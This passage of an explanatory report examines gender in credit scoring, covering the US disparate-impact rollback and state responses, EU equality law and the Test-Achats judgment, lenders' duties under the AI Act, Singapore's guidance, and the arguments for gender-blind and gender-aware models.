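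The change took effect on July 21, 2026, but courts may still reverse it. Consumer Finance Monitor, a legal blog, reports that four organisations sued in May but didn't ask the court to suspend the rule during the case. According to the blog, written arguments continue until January 12, 2027, and the case will probably be appealed, possibly to the Supreme Court. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), written for the National Consumer Law Center, reports that two more organisations, which the Center represents, sued in Massachusetts on October 29.

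### What remains under other American laws

Mortgage borrowers can still bring disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. For other loans, federal agencies have largely stopped enforcing disparate-impact rules. The Federal Trade Commission also stopped in August, according to Berry (2026) in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.

Several states have kept or strengthened their own rules:

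- **New York.** On the day the CFPB issued its rule, the state's Department of Financial Services reminded lenders that credit decisions with a disparate impact may still be unlawful there, according to the National Law Review's *NYDFS Reaffirms State Fair Lending Obligations* (2026).
- **New Jersey.** The state adopted a rule in December 2025 confirming that its discrimination law covers disparate impact, the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reports.
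- **Illinois.** A 2026 law gives borrowers an additional claim with an explicit disparate-impact standard, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Illinois Enacts Disparate Impact Standard for Credit Decisions* (2026).

A similar effort stalled in Delaware, according to the *September White Paper* (2026) from AFSA, a lenders' trade association. A lender that wants to use one model nationwide therefore still has reason to test it for disparate impact, but a borrower's protection now depends much more on where she lives.

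### Europe's equality rules and the Test-Achats judgment

In the European Union, Directive 2004/113/EC requires equal treatment of women and men in the supply of goods and services. It also forbids insurers from charging different premiums or paying different benefits based on sex. Member states could originally exempt insurers whose statistics justified a difference. The EU's Court of Justice struck down that exemption in 2011, in a case brought by the Belgian consumer association Test-Achats. The court held that the exemption undermined the directive's purpose because it had no time limit.

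*Gender as a Risk Factor* (2025), a study of Lithuanian lending, treats the judgment as part of a mandate for gender-neutral credit scoring. Alcarva describes it as a ruling on insurance, which is closer to what the Court decided. The exemption concerned insurance premiums and benefits, not interest rates on loans. The directive's general ban on treating someone less favourably because of sex is what binds lenders. The judgment matters to them mainly because it suggests that accurate statistics may not justify charging men and women different prices.

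The Lithuanian study examined 9,707 loans from a platform where individuals lend to one another. Men's odds of default were 37% higher than those of women with the same credit rating, age, education and loan amount, but the two groups' interest rates did not differ significantly. The study concludes that safer women subsidise riskier men, although it doesn't calculate the amount.

It also argues that any model without gender will misprice risk in this way "by construction", which is too strong a claim. Gender improved the predictions because the other variables missed something about repayment. The study had no information about borrowers' households, for instance, and a gender-blind model with better information might price the same women correctly.

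### Credit scoring under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Alcarva explains that this brings duties on risk management, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and data governance. Under Article 10, developers must use relevant and sufficiently representative data and examine them for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. The article also allows them, under strict conditions, to process especially sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias. EU data-protection law doesn't class sex as especially sensitive data, so a European lender can record gender for testing more easily than ethnicity, though it still needs a lawful reason. These duties don't permit the lender to charge women and men different prices.

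The Act, as adopted in 2024, scheduled these duties to start on August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2, 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. The duties therefore apply to lenders now only if that postponement did not become law.

A lender that builds a credit-scoring system on another company's general-purpose model bears most of the responsibility for it. Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a company that adapts a general-purpose system for a high-risk use becomes the legal provider of a high-risk system. The model's developer must give the lender technical documentation, but the lender has to show that the scoring system complies. It is unclear how the lender could vouch for trillions of tokens of training text that it has never seen, but it can at least test the system's decisions on its own files. If the lender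 buys a finished scoring system instead, the seller is normally the provider, and the lender has the lighter duties of a user, including human oversight.

American law also puts the responsibility on the lender, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act applies to whoever grants the credit. If a scoring system uses age and comes from several lenders' pooled data, Regulation B requires each lender to validate it on its own data when these become available. A lender that used a general-purpose model would be wise to do the same.

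### Singapore's looser rules

In 2018, Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, published principles for AI in finance that don't rule out personal attributes as inputs. It asks firms to justify using them, and to justify any decision that systematically disadvantages a group. Comparisons of lending law sometimes cite Singapore as a country where lenders may use gender, but the principles are guidance and don't give lenders a legal right to use it. A Singaporean lender could argue for a gender-aware model by showing that it corrects an error in women's estimated risk, whereas an American lender could not use the model even with that proof.

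### The case for blindness and the case for awareness

The main argument for blindness is that lenders should judge people as individuals. A man who has always repaid his debts shouldn't pay more because other men default. One objection is that every credit score judges people by the records of similar people, but an applicant can pay down a debt and can't do much about their sex. Pricing by sex can also offend a person's dignity in a way that pricing by card balance does not, especially after decades in which lenders treated women as unable to manage money.

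A more practical worry is that lenders could misuse gender data. Gender makes a model more accurate only if the records are free of prejudice. Lenders allowed to use gender could also charge women more wherever women default more often. If they were allowed to use race too, they could charge Black borrowers more on the American platform, where the model that used neither gender nor race underestimated those borrowers' risk.

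The argument for letting lenders consider gender starts from the principle that borrowers who pose equal risk should pay equal prices. In the short-file example, a gender-blind lender overcharges the women, and nobody would find the error without gender data for testing.

The argument about detection is stronger because detection doesn't require lenders to treat women and men differently. A lender can keep gender data away from the staff and models that make decisions, and use it only to check calibration. Bans on collecting gender data prevent that check. They also protect against misuse, but limits on access could partly provide the same protection.

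Whether a lender should then use gender to set prices is harder to decide, and depends on whether anything else can correct the error. For example, a record of who helped to repay a mortgage might let a model that doesn't see gender recognise safe borrowers of either sex. But lenders don't always know which data are missing, and using all the American platform's variables together did not remove the error.
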